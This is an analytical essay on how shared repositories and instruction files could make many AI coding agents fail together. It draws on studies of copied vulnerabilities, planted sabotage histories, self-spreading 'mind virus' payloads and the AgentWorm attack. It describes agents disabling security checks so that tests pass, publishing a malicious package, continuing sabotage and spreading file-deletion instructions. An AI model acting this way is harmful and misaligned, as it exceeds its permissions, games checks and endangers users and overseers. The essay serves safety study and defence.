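# Could Shared Code Make Many AI Coding Agents Fail at Once?

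## What the claim says and what it would take

Coding agents are language models that run in a loop with tools to read files, edit code and execute commands. Software teams give them tasks such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and many agents work on the same files, one after another or side by side. An agent generally begins a task with no memory of what earlier agents did, but it has the files they left behind, and those files can change how it works. Some AI safety researchers worry that shared files could therefore make many agents fail together. The strongest version of the claim is that such a failure could be catastrophic even though none of the agents seeks power.

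In a hypothetical case, an agent at a large company has to get a program's tests to pass, and one test fails because a security certificate has expired. (Programs use certificates to confirm a server's identity.) The agent switches certificate checking off, and the test passes. It then edits a guidance file that every agent in the company loads, adding an instruction to disable certificate checking if a connection fails. Over the next few weeks, thousands of agents load that instruction, some of them while working on payments or hospital records. Each finishes its own task, and the company ends up with hundreds of programs that will connect to an impostor server. An attacker who works out how to exploit one of them can use the same method on the rest.

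Parts of this case are real. Agents commonly generate such guidance files themselves, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). In August 2026, Scientific American described cybersecurity tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 runs of seven models. These actions included planting hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. Whether thousands of agents would act on such text is in dispute.

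### Where agents read and write

A repository stores a project's files and the history of their recorded changes. Developers and agents usually change the main code through a pull request, a proposed change that somebody can review before merging it. Automated tests often run at the same point. They execute the code and compare the result with the expected one, so they catch only what their writers thought to check. In the invented case, the tests did not catch the shortcut because it was a way of passing them.

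An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a file that coding agents load as guidance when they work in a repository. It typically lists the commands that install and test the project, along with style rules. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, according to the format's website. Agents also try to run the tests the file lists and fix any failures before they finish, so one file can both guide the work and specify how to check it. Ordinary code reaches the model only when the agent opens the file that contains it, while instruction files are given more prominence. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inserts CLAUDE.md near the start of the model's input and tells the model to follow it "exactly as written".

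Text or code can spread beyond a single project through packages and monorepos. A package is published code that other projects install and depend on. Python programmers get most of their packages from a public store called PyPI. A monorepo is one repository that holds the code of many projects or of a whole organisation. A line in its top-level instruction file could in principle reach every agent working in it. But large monorepos often split their instructions across several files, and agents give precedence to the file nearest to the code they are editing. OpenAI's main repository had 88 AGENTS.md files at the last count on the format's website, and a bad line in one of them would mostly affect agents working in that part of the code.

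### A shared trigger or spread

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each agent failed independently. This can happen in two ways. With a shared trigger, one input makes many agents fail without any agent copying another. For example, a person writes a misleading line in an instruction file, and every agent that loads the file makes the same mistake. With spread, a behaviour passes from one agent to another because the second reads something the first wrote.

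Epidemiologists make much the same distinction. A training lesson from the CDC, the US public health agency, contrasts outbreaks from a common source, such as a single meal, with propagated outbreaks, which pass from person to person. After one contaminated meal, cases rise quickly to a peak and then decline gradually, with most occurring within one incubation period. A propagated outbreak produces a series of increasingly tall peaks, one incubation period apart. In an intermediate pattern, the source remains for weeks or months and cases climb gradually to a plateau. A bad line that goes unnoticed in an instruction file would cause failures in this intermediate pattern.

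A shared trigger and spread need different remedies. If the cause is a shared trigger, finding and removing the input stops new failures, although the faulty code that agents have already written remains. Exposing a few agents to a new input before the rest, and using several different models, also reduces the chance that one input makes all of them fail. Removing the original text does little against spread, because by then the affected agents have written copies elsewhere. Stopping spread requires limiting where agents can write, checking what they write before others load it, and tracing the copies.

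The invented case has elements of both a shared trigger and spread, though the line spread only one step, from the first agent to its readers. If the readers obey the line and write nothing similar into other guidance, deleting it ends the problem, much as with a shared trigger. Deleting it is not enough if they copy the advice into other instruction files or leave code that later agents imitate.

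Terminology varies, which causes some confusion. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) uses "environment-agent spread" for cases where a feature of a shared environment sets off many agents at once, which is called a shared trigger above. Insurers use different categories. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes losses across independent deployments caused by a shared external trigger, "systemic" losses that arise when agents interact, and single points of failure, meaning dependence on a handful of model providers.

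That third category matters here because if all the agents run on one model, they share its weaknesses, and adding more agents does not average these out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses mathematical models with illustrative numbers to argue that redundancy, detection and reversal reduce the risk specific to each agent but not the risk they share. A second agent that checks the first is a weak safeguard if the same text misleads both.

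### Recklessness is enough

A reckless agent does harm in pursuing its task, without aiming to gain or keep power. The agent that switched off certificate checking is an example. It needed only a task, a shortcut and permission to edit a shared file.

The term is close to what Anthropic, in an assessment published in September 2026, calls recklessness, "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was looking for the secret data that was the exercise's target when it registered an account on PyPI and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the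 package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

This is good evidence that serious harm does not require a power-seeking agent. It is weaker evidence about everyday coding, because the exercise had told the model to attack something and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But in its simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models misbehaved in roughly 30%.

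The line between recklessness and something worse is also not always clear. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the research organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involve deception as well as overreach. But an agent may hide a shortcut only so that its task counts as done, which is still reckless in the sense above. The catalogue doesn't count uneventful runs, so it gives no rate of incidents.

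Other writers assume more ambitious agents. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, is mainly concerned with long-term goals that propagate themselves, with shared codebases as one of several channels. The claim about reckless agents doesn't require such goals, so a safety evaluation that looks for hidden, lasting goals could pass every agent in the invented case.

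### What correlation does to the number of failures

Suppose N agents each have a chance p of failing, and let r be the correlation between any two of them: 0 if their failures are independent, 1 if they always fail or succeed together. The expected number of failures is Np whatever r is. What changes is the variance, the usual measure of how far the number strays from its average:

$$\text{Variance} = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

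The formula comes from scoring each agent 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, then finding the variance of the total. One agent's score has variance p(1−p), so N agents contribute Np(1−p). Each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of agents adds a covariance of r·p(1−p). *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) derives the formula to explain why AI agents competing for a limited resource overload it more often than agents that choose at random.

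With 10,000 agent runs a day and a one-in-a-thousand chance that each fails, the expected number of failures is ten a day whether r is 0 or 0.1. If r = 0, the variance is 9.99 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 3, so nearly every day has between one and twenty failures. If r = 0.1, the bracket grows to about 1,001, the variance to about 10,000 and the standard deviation to about 100.

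A standard deviation of 100 around an average of 10 looks odd, because the number of failures cannot be negative. The simplest way to produce it is a rare trigger. Nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day, all the agents receive the same bad input, each has a 10% chance of failing on it, and about 1,000 fail, so the average is still 10 a day. Someone who watched this fleet for two months would quite likely see no failures and conclude that it was very safe.

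Adding more agents does not help either. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation shrinks relative to the average as the fleet grows. With r = 0.1 and p = 0.001, it never falls below about ten times the average, however many agents there are.

The formula does not distinguish between causes of correlation, so failures with a shared trigger and failures that spread from one agent to another can give the same r. The value of r also does not determine how bad the worst days are. With the same p and r, the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated failures, produces at least one failure on about 6% of days and more than 1,000 on only about one day in 400.

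We would need measurements of rare, harmful failures to know whether 0.1 is a reasonable value for r. On common failures, r can be far higher. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) ran pairs of agents on the same missions. When both agents used the same model, the first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. Independent agents with those rates would fail together on 14.6% of missions, but these two failed together on 36.3%, a correlation of about 0.9. The effect also appeared when neither agent saw the other's output, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. But agents from different vendors showed a strong association too, which suggests that some missions were hard for all of them. And failures at a rate of 40% may be a poor guide to failures at a rate of one in a thousand.

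### How much harm makes a catastrophe

The claim needs a threshold for harm as well as for the number of failures, because a thousand failures may do little harm if each one takes up an hour of an engineer's time.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes "arising from a single incident": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage to and loss of property, including intangible property (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be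 murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

That last restriction doesn't fit reckless coding agents well. If ten thousand agents wrecked customers' records by following a bad instruction, it isn't obvious that they would have mounted a cyberattack, stolen anything or escaped anyone's control. The parts of the definition useful for the claim about shared code are the two amounts and the requirement of a single incident. Here, a catastrophe means harm on that scale from one connected event, whatever kind of conduct caused it, which is a far lower bar than human extinction.

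Because the failures must be "connected", the claim requires many failures with a common cause whose combined harm passes $1 billion. Unrelated bugs that together cost $1 billion over a year would not count, nor would a single agent that destroyed $1 billion worth of data by itself. Ten connected failures would have to cost an average of $100 million each to reach the threshold. With 1,000 failures the average falls to $1 million, and with 10,000 it falls to $100,000, which is within the range of an ordinary bad outage at a mid-sized company.

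Adding up the damage each agent would do alone can also understate the total, because some actions do damage only when many agents take them at once. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A single agent doing this would have been only a nuisance. Addition can overstate the total too, since a hundred agents that break the same service cause only one outage.

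### The steps and the barriers

For shared code to cause a catastrophe of this kind, several things have to be true.

1. Text already in a repository changes what an agent does, and can lead it into harm that its user did not ask for.
2. The behaviour copies itself from agent to agent. For this to keep growing, the reproduction number, the average number of new agents that take up the behaviour from each agent that has it, must be above 1. A shared trigger can do without this step.
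3. Agents that meet the same text respond alike, because they run on the same model or on similar ones.
4. The text, or the code that results from it, reaches enough systems, through a widely used package or a monorepo.

Any one of three barriers could keep an incident small, provided it works before the harm passes the threshold. Human reviewers can stop a harmful change before anyone merges it. Version control, the software that records every change, lets developers roll the code back to an earlier state. Most repositories are also separate, so an agent that damages one project may be unable to reach the next.

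## How text already in a repository changes what an agent does

### One agent at work

OpenSC, an open-source project that lets programs use smart cards, has a function that picks a free location on a card for a new file. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed the middle of that function. They gave OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, a short description of what the missing lines should do.

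An agent gets its information about a project from its context, the text that the model receives as input each time it chooses a next step. In most agents, the program that runs the loop loads the instruction files into the context when a session starts and keeps them there until the session ends (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026, *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*). Different products use different files. *Toward Instructions-as-Code* (Arabat and Sayagh, 2026), drawing on the vendors' documentation, lists CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, copilot-instructions.md for GitHub's Copilot, and a folder of rules for the code editor Cursor. A bad line in one of these files may therefore not reach another vendor's agents, unless the project's files refer to each other.

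The agent has to find the rest. In OpenSC, it searched for the gap and for functions with similar names, and the results went into its context. One result was a function for another type of card, MyEID. The agent opened that file, wrote that the logic matched what it had to write, and pasted the block into the gap.

Sun and colleagues prepared two versions of the repository, one in which the MyEID function checked that there was room for two more bytes before writing them, and one without that check. The agent had the same task in each version and copied the code it found. The code without the check crashed on an input already known to trigger the bug.

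Besides copying stored code, an agent may obey an explicit instruction in stored text or continue misconduct that it finds signs of. All three could happen at the hypothetical company whose agent switched off certificate checking. The line in the guidance file is an instruction, and each program with the checks off is a template for the next one. A saved log of how the first agent got its test to pass would be a sign of earlier misconduct.

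### How closely agents follow instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team on 438 real programming tasks. Of these, 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of issues from popular Python projects. The researchers built the other 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents attempted every task without an instruction file and with one generated by an agent. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file.

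The agents generally followed the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one project, the averages were 2.5 times when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 when it did not. Some of this difference may come from the projects, since a project whose file mentions uv is probably set up to use it. But with a file, the agents also ran more tests, read more files and used more project-specific tools than they did on the same tasks without one.

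Doing what the files asked did not make the agents noticeably more successful. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the SWE-bench tasks and by 2 points on the new ones, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. Generated files also made the work at least 20% more expensive. (The abstract of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, was harsher, saying that such files "tend to reduce task success rates". The newer full version does not support that.)

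The agents' compliance is the important result for the claim about shared failures, because it means one line of text can shift the behaviour of models from several companies in the same direction. But the instructions in this experiment were ordinary ones about tools and tests, so we can't tell from the results how often an agent would obey a line telling it to switch off a security check.

Instruction files have had mixed results in real projects. Arabat and Sayagh compared 15,549 pull requests by agents in 148 projects, before and after each project added its first instruction file. The share of pull requests merged rose by at least a fifth in 27.7% of projects and fell by at least a fifth in 26.35%. Some projects had as few as five pull requests on either side of the change, so much of this variation may be chance.

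Dos Santos and colleagues checked 100 instruction files from popular open-source projects for six "smells", which are signs of a likely problem rather than proven errors. They detected at least one in 91 of the files, though most of the smells are clutter. The most common, flagged in 62 files, is repeating style rules that automatic tools already enforce, and 42 files were flagged for having 200 lines or more. The counts include some false alarms. The researchers used a language model to detect four of the smells, and they rejected 24 of its findings in their own check.

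Contradictory instructions are a more serious fault. The model flagged 28 files for them, and the researchers confirmed 16. One project's file gave two different folders for new components, so an agent could not obey both instructions. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules and that it follows rules less well when files are longer. Such faults make agents less predictable, but they could also make a shared failure less likely, since some agents would ignore a bad instruction.

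Twenty-four of the files had never changed since their creation, although their projects were not abandoned. Two of the projects had more than 1,500 later changes to other files. A harmful line in one of those 24 files would have stayed there for every agent that loaded the file.

None of the six smells covers dangerous instructions. The researchers left out exposed secret keys, for example, because that problem isn't specific to coding agents. So the 91% figure is very weak evidence of how many instruction files would lead an agent to cause harm.

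### Existing code as a template

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran two experiments to measure how much the security of existing code affects the code that agents add. In both, they kept the task fixed and changed only the surrounding code.

The first had 96 tasks. In each, an agent had to write one of 24 backend applications (the part of a web service that runs on the server) in one of four programming frameworks. The repository either held no other applications or already held up to five finished ones, which the new application did not need in order to work. The researchers made a secure version of each finished application and an insecure one with common flaws, such as letting a visitor read files outside the intended folder or storing passwords unsafely. The agent's application counted as a success only if it worked correctly and withstood a set of automated attacks.

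The experiment used three models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Insecure neighbouring code lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbouring code, from 2.1 points for Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbouring code raised the rate by 4.4 points on average, so the models copy good code too.

The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects, including OpenSC and the video software FFmpeg. Each pair started from a known memory-safety bug, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers can sometimes use such bugs to take over a program. The researchers removed the code around the bug and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one task than in the other. The researchers created this difference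 by editing the similar code for one task and leaving it as the developers had written it for the other. An attempt succeeded if the project built and did not crash on the input that triggered the original bug.

Here the effect was much larger. The test added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the three earlier models, and all five did worse when the similar code was insecure. The gap in success rate averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49, with the largest drop in GPT-5.6 Sol, from 91% to 42%. The models may have seen the original code in training, since the projects are public, but this did not prevent the drop.

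The 3.4 and 35.4 figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for insecure code compared with no code and the second is for insecure code compared with secure code. For the backend tasks, the difference between insecure and secure code is 7.8 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is still smaller than 35.4 because agents in the C and C++ projects have to use the surrounding code, whereas the backend applications stand alone.

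The choice of tasks probably matters too. Of 804 known bugs whose fix touched a single function, only 253 had similar enough code elsewhere in the project, and the researchers reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept 20. The 35.4-point gap therefore applies to tasks where the project already contains similar code to copy. The average effect across all the work that coding agents do is probably smaller.

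The agents mostly reproduced particular insecure patterns that fitted the task, rather than becoming careless in general. When the neighbouring applications had only types of flaw that did not apply to the new one, the effects were small and inconsistent. A bad way of storing passwords would therefore tend to appear in other programs that store passwords, which limits how far it spreads but also makes the resulting flaws alike.

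#### What prompts can change

The 3.4-point drop and the 35.4-point gap come from prompts that mentioned neither security nor existing code. Asking agents to explore the repository and follow its "structure and code style" made the copying worse. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings grew to between 39 and 55 points. In the backend tasks, the drop that insecure neighbouring code caused for GLM 5.3 doubled from 4.5 points to 9. Many instruction files contain a similar request about style, which is harmless in itself but can strengthen the effect of bad code that somebody else wrote.

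The researchers told agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it, but this helped only partly. In the C and C++ projects, the warning narrowed the gap for every model. In the backend tasks, it returned Opus 5 to its level with no neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and did nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours, which suggests that agents relied less on all existing code instead of picking out the bad parts.

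A general reminder to follow security best practices worked about as well. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt when the similar code was secure, but in only 68% when it was insecure. Across the five models, gaps of 11 to 32 percentage points between secure and insecure similar code remained with one or the other of these warnings.

### Recognising a flaw after copying it

Sun and colleagues tested whether the agents copied these flaws because they could not recognize them. They went back to flawed C and C++ code that three of the models had written and made two copies of each finished conversation. In one copy they asked the agent whether its code contained any bugs, and in the other they asked why it had written the code that way.

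On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. In 76.5% of cases, they explained their choice by pointing to other code in the project with a similar flaw. Both percentages cover the same pieces of flawed code, so the agents must have done both in at least 46% of cases.

The most likely explanation is that writing code and reviewing it draw on different knowledge. An agent asked to fill a gap looks for how the project already does similar things, and it seems to follow whatever working code is nearby. The request doesn't prompt it to check whether that code is safe, as a question about bugs would. The effect of the security reminders fits this explanation, since a single sentence brought out knowledge the models already had. Sun and colleagues say the agents prioritized consistency with the project over security.

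The paired design, in which changing only the similar code changed the result, is stronger evidence than the agents' own explanations. An agent asked to justify its code can cite a similar function because it is a plausible reason, whether or not it was the actual cause.

Agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless somebody asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in the closing message of 11.8% of its flawed attempts, Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. A separate AI reviewer told to look for bugs might do better.

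### Signs of earlier misbehaviour

An agent could also copy an earlier agent's behaviour, such as cutting corners or cheating. This would be more worrying than copying a flaw, because the behaviour could carry over to tasks that look quite different. The evidence for this is mixed and comes mostly from planted conversation histories.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in April 2026, describes a test of four Claude models acting as research agents at an AI company. A different model wrote realistic histories in which an agent begins to sabotage a piece of safety research. The testers cut these histories off partway and gave them to the tested model as its own work so far. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in 0%. None of the four sabotaged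 anything without a planted history.

How the text is presented seems to matter a great deal. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that after reading examples of risky financial advice, models showed broad misalignment 3.9% of the time when the examples appeared as an assistant's logs and 0% when they appeared as documents. Asking the model to continue in the preceding style raised these rates to 52.3% for logs and 68% for documents.

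Most of what an agent reads in a repository resembles a document, which is reassuring. But asking an agent to follow a project's conventions also asks it to continue what is already there, so the same combination could arise in ordinary coding. One result counts against this. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the existing style in repositories full of flaws that did not apply to the task, the security of the new code hardly changed.

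Telling models to stay consistent with earlier actions can make them much more likely to act harmfully if those actions were harmful. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models short scenarios in which three harmful actions had already taken place, then offered two safe and two unsafe next steps. With a neutral prompt, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose an unsafe step. With one added sentence telling them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, they chose an unsafe step in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The same sentence had little effect when the earlier actions were safe, with no model choosing an unsafe step more than 8% of the time.

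Some models chose unsafe steps even without the added sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios under the neutral prompt, though this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options. The scenarios were multiple-choice questions, the models' step-by-step reasoning was switched off where possible, and the added sentence comes close to an order to misbehave. The results show that a bad history can matter a great deal under the wrong instruction, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a coding project.

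Another weakness of planted histories is that models may detect them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 histories of misconduct and asked whether it had written the earlier messages. It answered no in 88% of cases. If models behave better when a history looks planted, tests like UK AISI's understate the risk. But the 88% may overstate how well models can tell, because the study had no genuine histories of serious misconduct for comparison, and a later model, Opus 4.6, denied writing most of its own successful coding work.

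An agent starting a new task in a repository normally finds what another agent left in the repository, such as a disabled test, a note or a commit message, but not that agent's conversation. The planted histories are more like one agent taking over another's unfinished session, so they are only indirect evidence that agents continue misconduct when they find traces of it in files. There is direct evidence that agents follow instructions and copy code they find there.

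Even that direct evidence covers only what Sun and colleagues call "one implementation step", and no second agent worked from the flawed code that the first had written. Most of the harm they measured came from common defects, such as a missing length check or an unsafely stored password. Attackers can exploit such defects, but none of the agents wiped a database or attacked another system because of something it had read in the code.

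## Whether harmful behaviour copies itself from agent to agent

An agent that copies a flaw from existing code produces one more flawed program. The flaw spreads only if that program leads another agent to repeat it, and that agent's work leads others to do the same. Epidemiologists describe such chains with the reproduction number, R, which can also be used for agents that read each other's files.

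### When a behaviour grows and when it dies out

Suppose an agent has picked up a bad habit, such as switching off certificate checks. With probability w, it writes the habit somewhere that other agents will read. With probability m, that change gets into the main code and stays there. Then n later agents read the changed file, and a share a of them adopts the habit. The average number of new adopters from each adopter is

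$$R = n \times a \times w \times m$$

The values a = 0.2, w = 0.1 and m = 0.9 are illustrative, not measured. If 50 agents read each changed file, R is 0.9. One adopter leads to 0.9 more on average, then 0.81, and so on, so the habit reaches about ten agents on average, including the first, before it disappears. If 500 equally careless agents read each changed file, R is 9. The first adopter leads to 9 more on average, then 81, then 729, until the habit runs out of new agents to reach or somebody intervenes. With these values, R first exceeds 1 when a changed file has 56 readers.

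The number of agents that read a bad line depends on how long it stays in the file as well as on the size of the project. If 50 agents load the file every day, a line that stays for one day has 50 readers, and one that stays for ten days has 500. The speed of detection can therefore determine whether R is above or below 1.

R is an average, and individual outcomes vary widely around it. An adopter leaves a lasting trace only 9% of the time (w × m), so even when R is 9, about 91% of habits that begin in a single agent spread no further. The other 9% reach about 100 agents in the next step and are then almost certain to keep spreading. A company that has seen several bad habits die out therefore has only weak evidence that R is below 1.

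The formula also treats every reader as new. This assumption fits agents better than people, because an agent that starts each task with no memory cannot become immune. But an agent that writes the habit into a file that already contains it does not spread it further, so R falls as more of a project's files contain the habit. If agents follow a bad line but never write it anywhere else, w is zero and the line is only a shared trigger.

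### Spread within a team of coding agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas can spread this way. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. In their first experiment, six agents worked on a software project for 30 turns each. Five took tasks from a queue, worked in shared files, kept their own memory files and could message one another. The sixth could only send messages, and its instructions gave it an ideology and told it to win the others over.

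Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were the supremacy of one country over the rest and the supremacy of AI over humans. A language model rewrote the wording over several generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

They tried two layouts. In the first, the sixth agent could message all the others. In the second, it could message only one agent, so the idea had to pass through that agent to reach the rest.

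At the end, the five agents learned that their context was about to be wiped and had one last turn to write in their memory files. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, for a file that clearly advocated the ideology, counted as an infection. This standard is strict, but it only works if the agents take notes. DeepSeek V3.2 counted as uninfected by the AI welfare ideology because it didn't write to its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of ability.

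Apart from that case, the harmless ideologies spread among agents running every model in the comparison. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one trial, infected Gemini agents abandoned their tasks, altered the project's code and sent a request to the cloud system hosting them. No such request occurred in the other 19 trials. Agents much more often edited start-up files so that the ideology would persist, or wrote programs meant to help it spread.

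Adoption was low in the second layout, where the idea had to pass through an intermediary, although it got through in some trials. This result is more relevant to the claim about shared code than the higher rates in the first layout, where one agent could reach all the others and did much of the persuading itself. That is closer to a shared trigger than to spread from agent to agent. However, the wording had evolved in the first layout, so it may have been poorly suited to the second.

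### Spread after the context is wiped

The team's agents could keep reinforcing an idea by talking about it, but coding agents that work on a repository weeks apart cannot. The second experiment is therefore more relevant in one respect. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a chain of agents, each of which had its own files and lost its conversation at the end of every session. One of these files, SOUL.md, held the agent's identity and main instructions, and the program running the agent inserted it into the model's instructions at the start of each session. The design comes from OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running autonomous agents.

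An infected agent talked with a fresh one for ten turns each. In most of these tests, the fresh agent counted as infected if its files now held the payload (the text of the mind virus) and would probably prompt it to pass the payload on. The newly infected agent then restarted with no memory of the conversation and met another fresh agent. The share of meetings that led to infection gives the probability of infection, p, at each step of the chain. A mind virus tends to grow if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, which is a simpler form of the condition R > 1.

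Some ideologies travelled ten steps, but many changed on the way. One payload originally contained the claim that agents depended on American technology and should recognise its special place in the world. Several steps later, the agents were telling each other that they depended on Linux and a common type of processor. The infection rate did not fall as the content drifted. An idea can therefore keep spreading after it has lost the part that made it harmful, and presumably a harmless one could become harmful. Payloads with instructions to copy them exactly drifted less.

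The researchers also tested four payloads that each called for a specific action: creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a tool so that it marked every file the user committed, deleting files from the user's home folder, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running Haiku 4.5 and agents running Gemini 3 Flash, with infection rates that stayed mostly constant after a small early drop.

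Being harmful thus only partly stopped a payload from spreading. Haiku never spread a harmful ideology along the chain, but it did pass on an instruction to delete files when the payload presented this as routine tidying. A payload meant to steal secrets did not spread with Haiku but had some success with Gemini. The deletion result is more worrying for everyday coding, because an agent can be reckless without having an ideology.

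#### Identity files and ordinary files

How well a payload spread depended heavily on where the agent had saved it. After the first step, 88% of infected agents had it in the identity file and 12% had it only in another file. Agents with the payload in the identity file infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for the others. Most of this gap arose because the others often overlooked or ignored the payload. In 68% of their meetings, the infection failed because they did not pass the payload on properly, compared with 23% for agents with it in the identity file.

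Agents load a repository's instruction files at the start of a session, so these files resemble the identity file, while most code and notes resemble the ordinary files. A bad idea in AGENTS.md is therefore likely to have a much higher R than the same idea in a project's documentation, even if the same number of agents open each file.

Agents with the payload in the identity file passed it on in about 77% of meetings, and the other agent then took it up about 71% of the time. Both rates are far above the illustrative values of a and w (0.1 and 0.2). The average probability of infection across both groups was about 50%, so a mind virus would tend to grow if each infected agent met more than two others.

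But the researchers had optimised the payloads for this setting, mostly on two models chosen partly for their susceptibility. The fresh agents had little else to do. No reviewer or automated test checked an agent's changes to its own identity file, so nothing in the chain corresponded to m. The payload also travelled between agents as a message, as it did at first in the coding team, so neither experiment isolated spread through a shared repository.

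#### Differences between models

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain as well. Even when the researchers put a payload directly into its identity file, it deleted the text and warned the agent it was supposed to infect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was otherwise empty. Both models treated self-copying as a reason to refuse, whatever the payload asked for.

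More capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 rejected AI supremacy in the coding team but was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5 to the action payloads. A company could easily choose a model that resists one kind of mind virus but not another.

Deliberate attacks have also spread in the laboratory. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran one against OpenClaw in 2,250 trials on five models. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials and continued for up to five steps. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped it completely. None of the public configurations the researchers examined had the controls needed to break the chain switched on.

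### What stops a mind virus

Adding a one-paragraph warning to the identity file stopped action payloads from infecting agents in the chain. The warning told agents that some others had been infected with self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of such an idea. Some of the agents that had the warning persuaded the infected agent to clean up its own file.

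Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to breed payloads that could overcome the warning. They tested more than 150 payloads over 15 generations against Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one step. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one search method. A determined attacker might still find wording that makes the model ignore the warning.

Having work to do also reduced the spread, mostly by distracting the agents. Infected agents that found unfinished project files often went back to the project and did not pass the payload on. Coding agents nearly always have a task, so a mind virus unrelated to that task would probably spread less well among them than in the basic chain. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were talking on a social network.

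The researchers also looked for mind viruses outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They started with 1.4 million posts from before mid-March 2026 and removed a large spam campaign, which left about 700,000. A keyword search for phrases such as "repost this" cut these to about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified roughly 2,000 of them, by about 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. The researchers then searched all the posts for matching links, repeated phrases and similar content.

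In several clusters that looked at first like successful spread, a few accounts had written most of the posts. In the largest campaign, accounts asked agents to post in a particular forum and to include the same invitation in their future posts. Seven accounts that posted at regular intervals produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied but stopped soon after the seven did, so the campaign had spread at most one step beyond those accounts.

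A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to actually spreading from agent to agent. Posts about it continued for a short while after its main promoter slowed down. But it had also become popular with people online, so some of the later posts may have come from agents whose owners had told them to join in.

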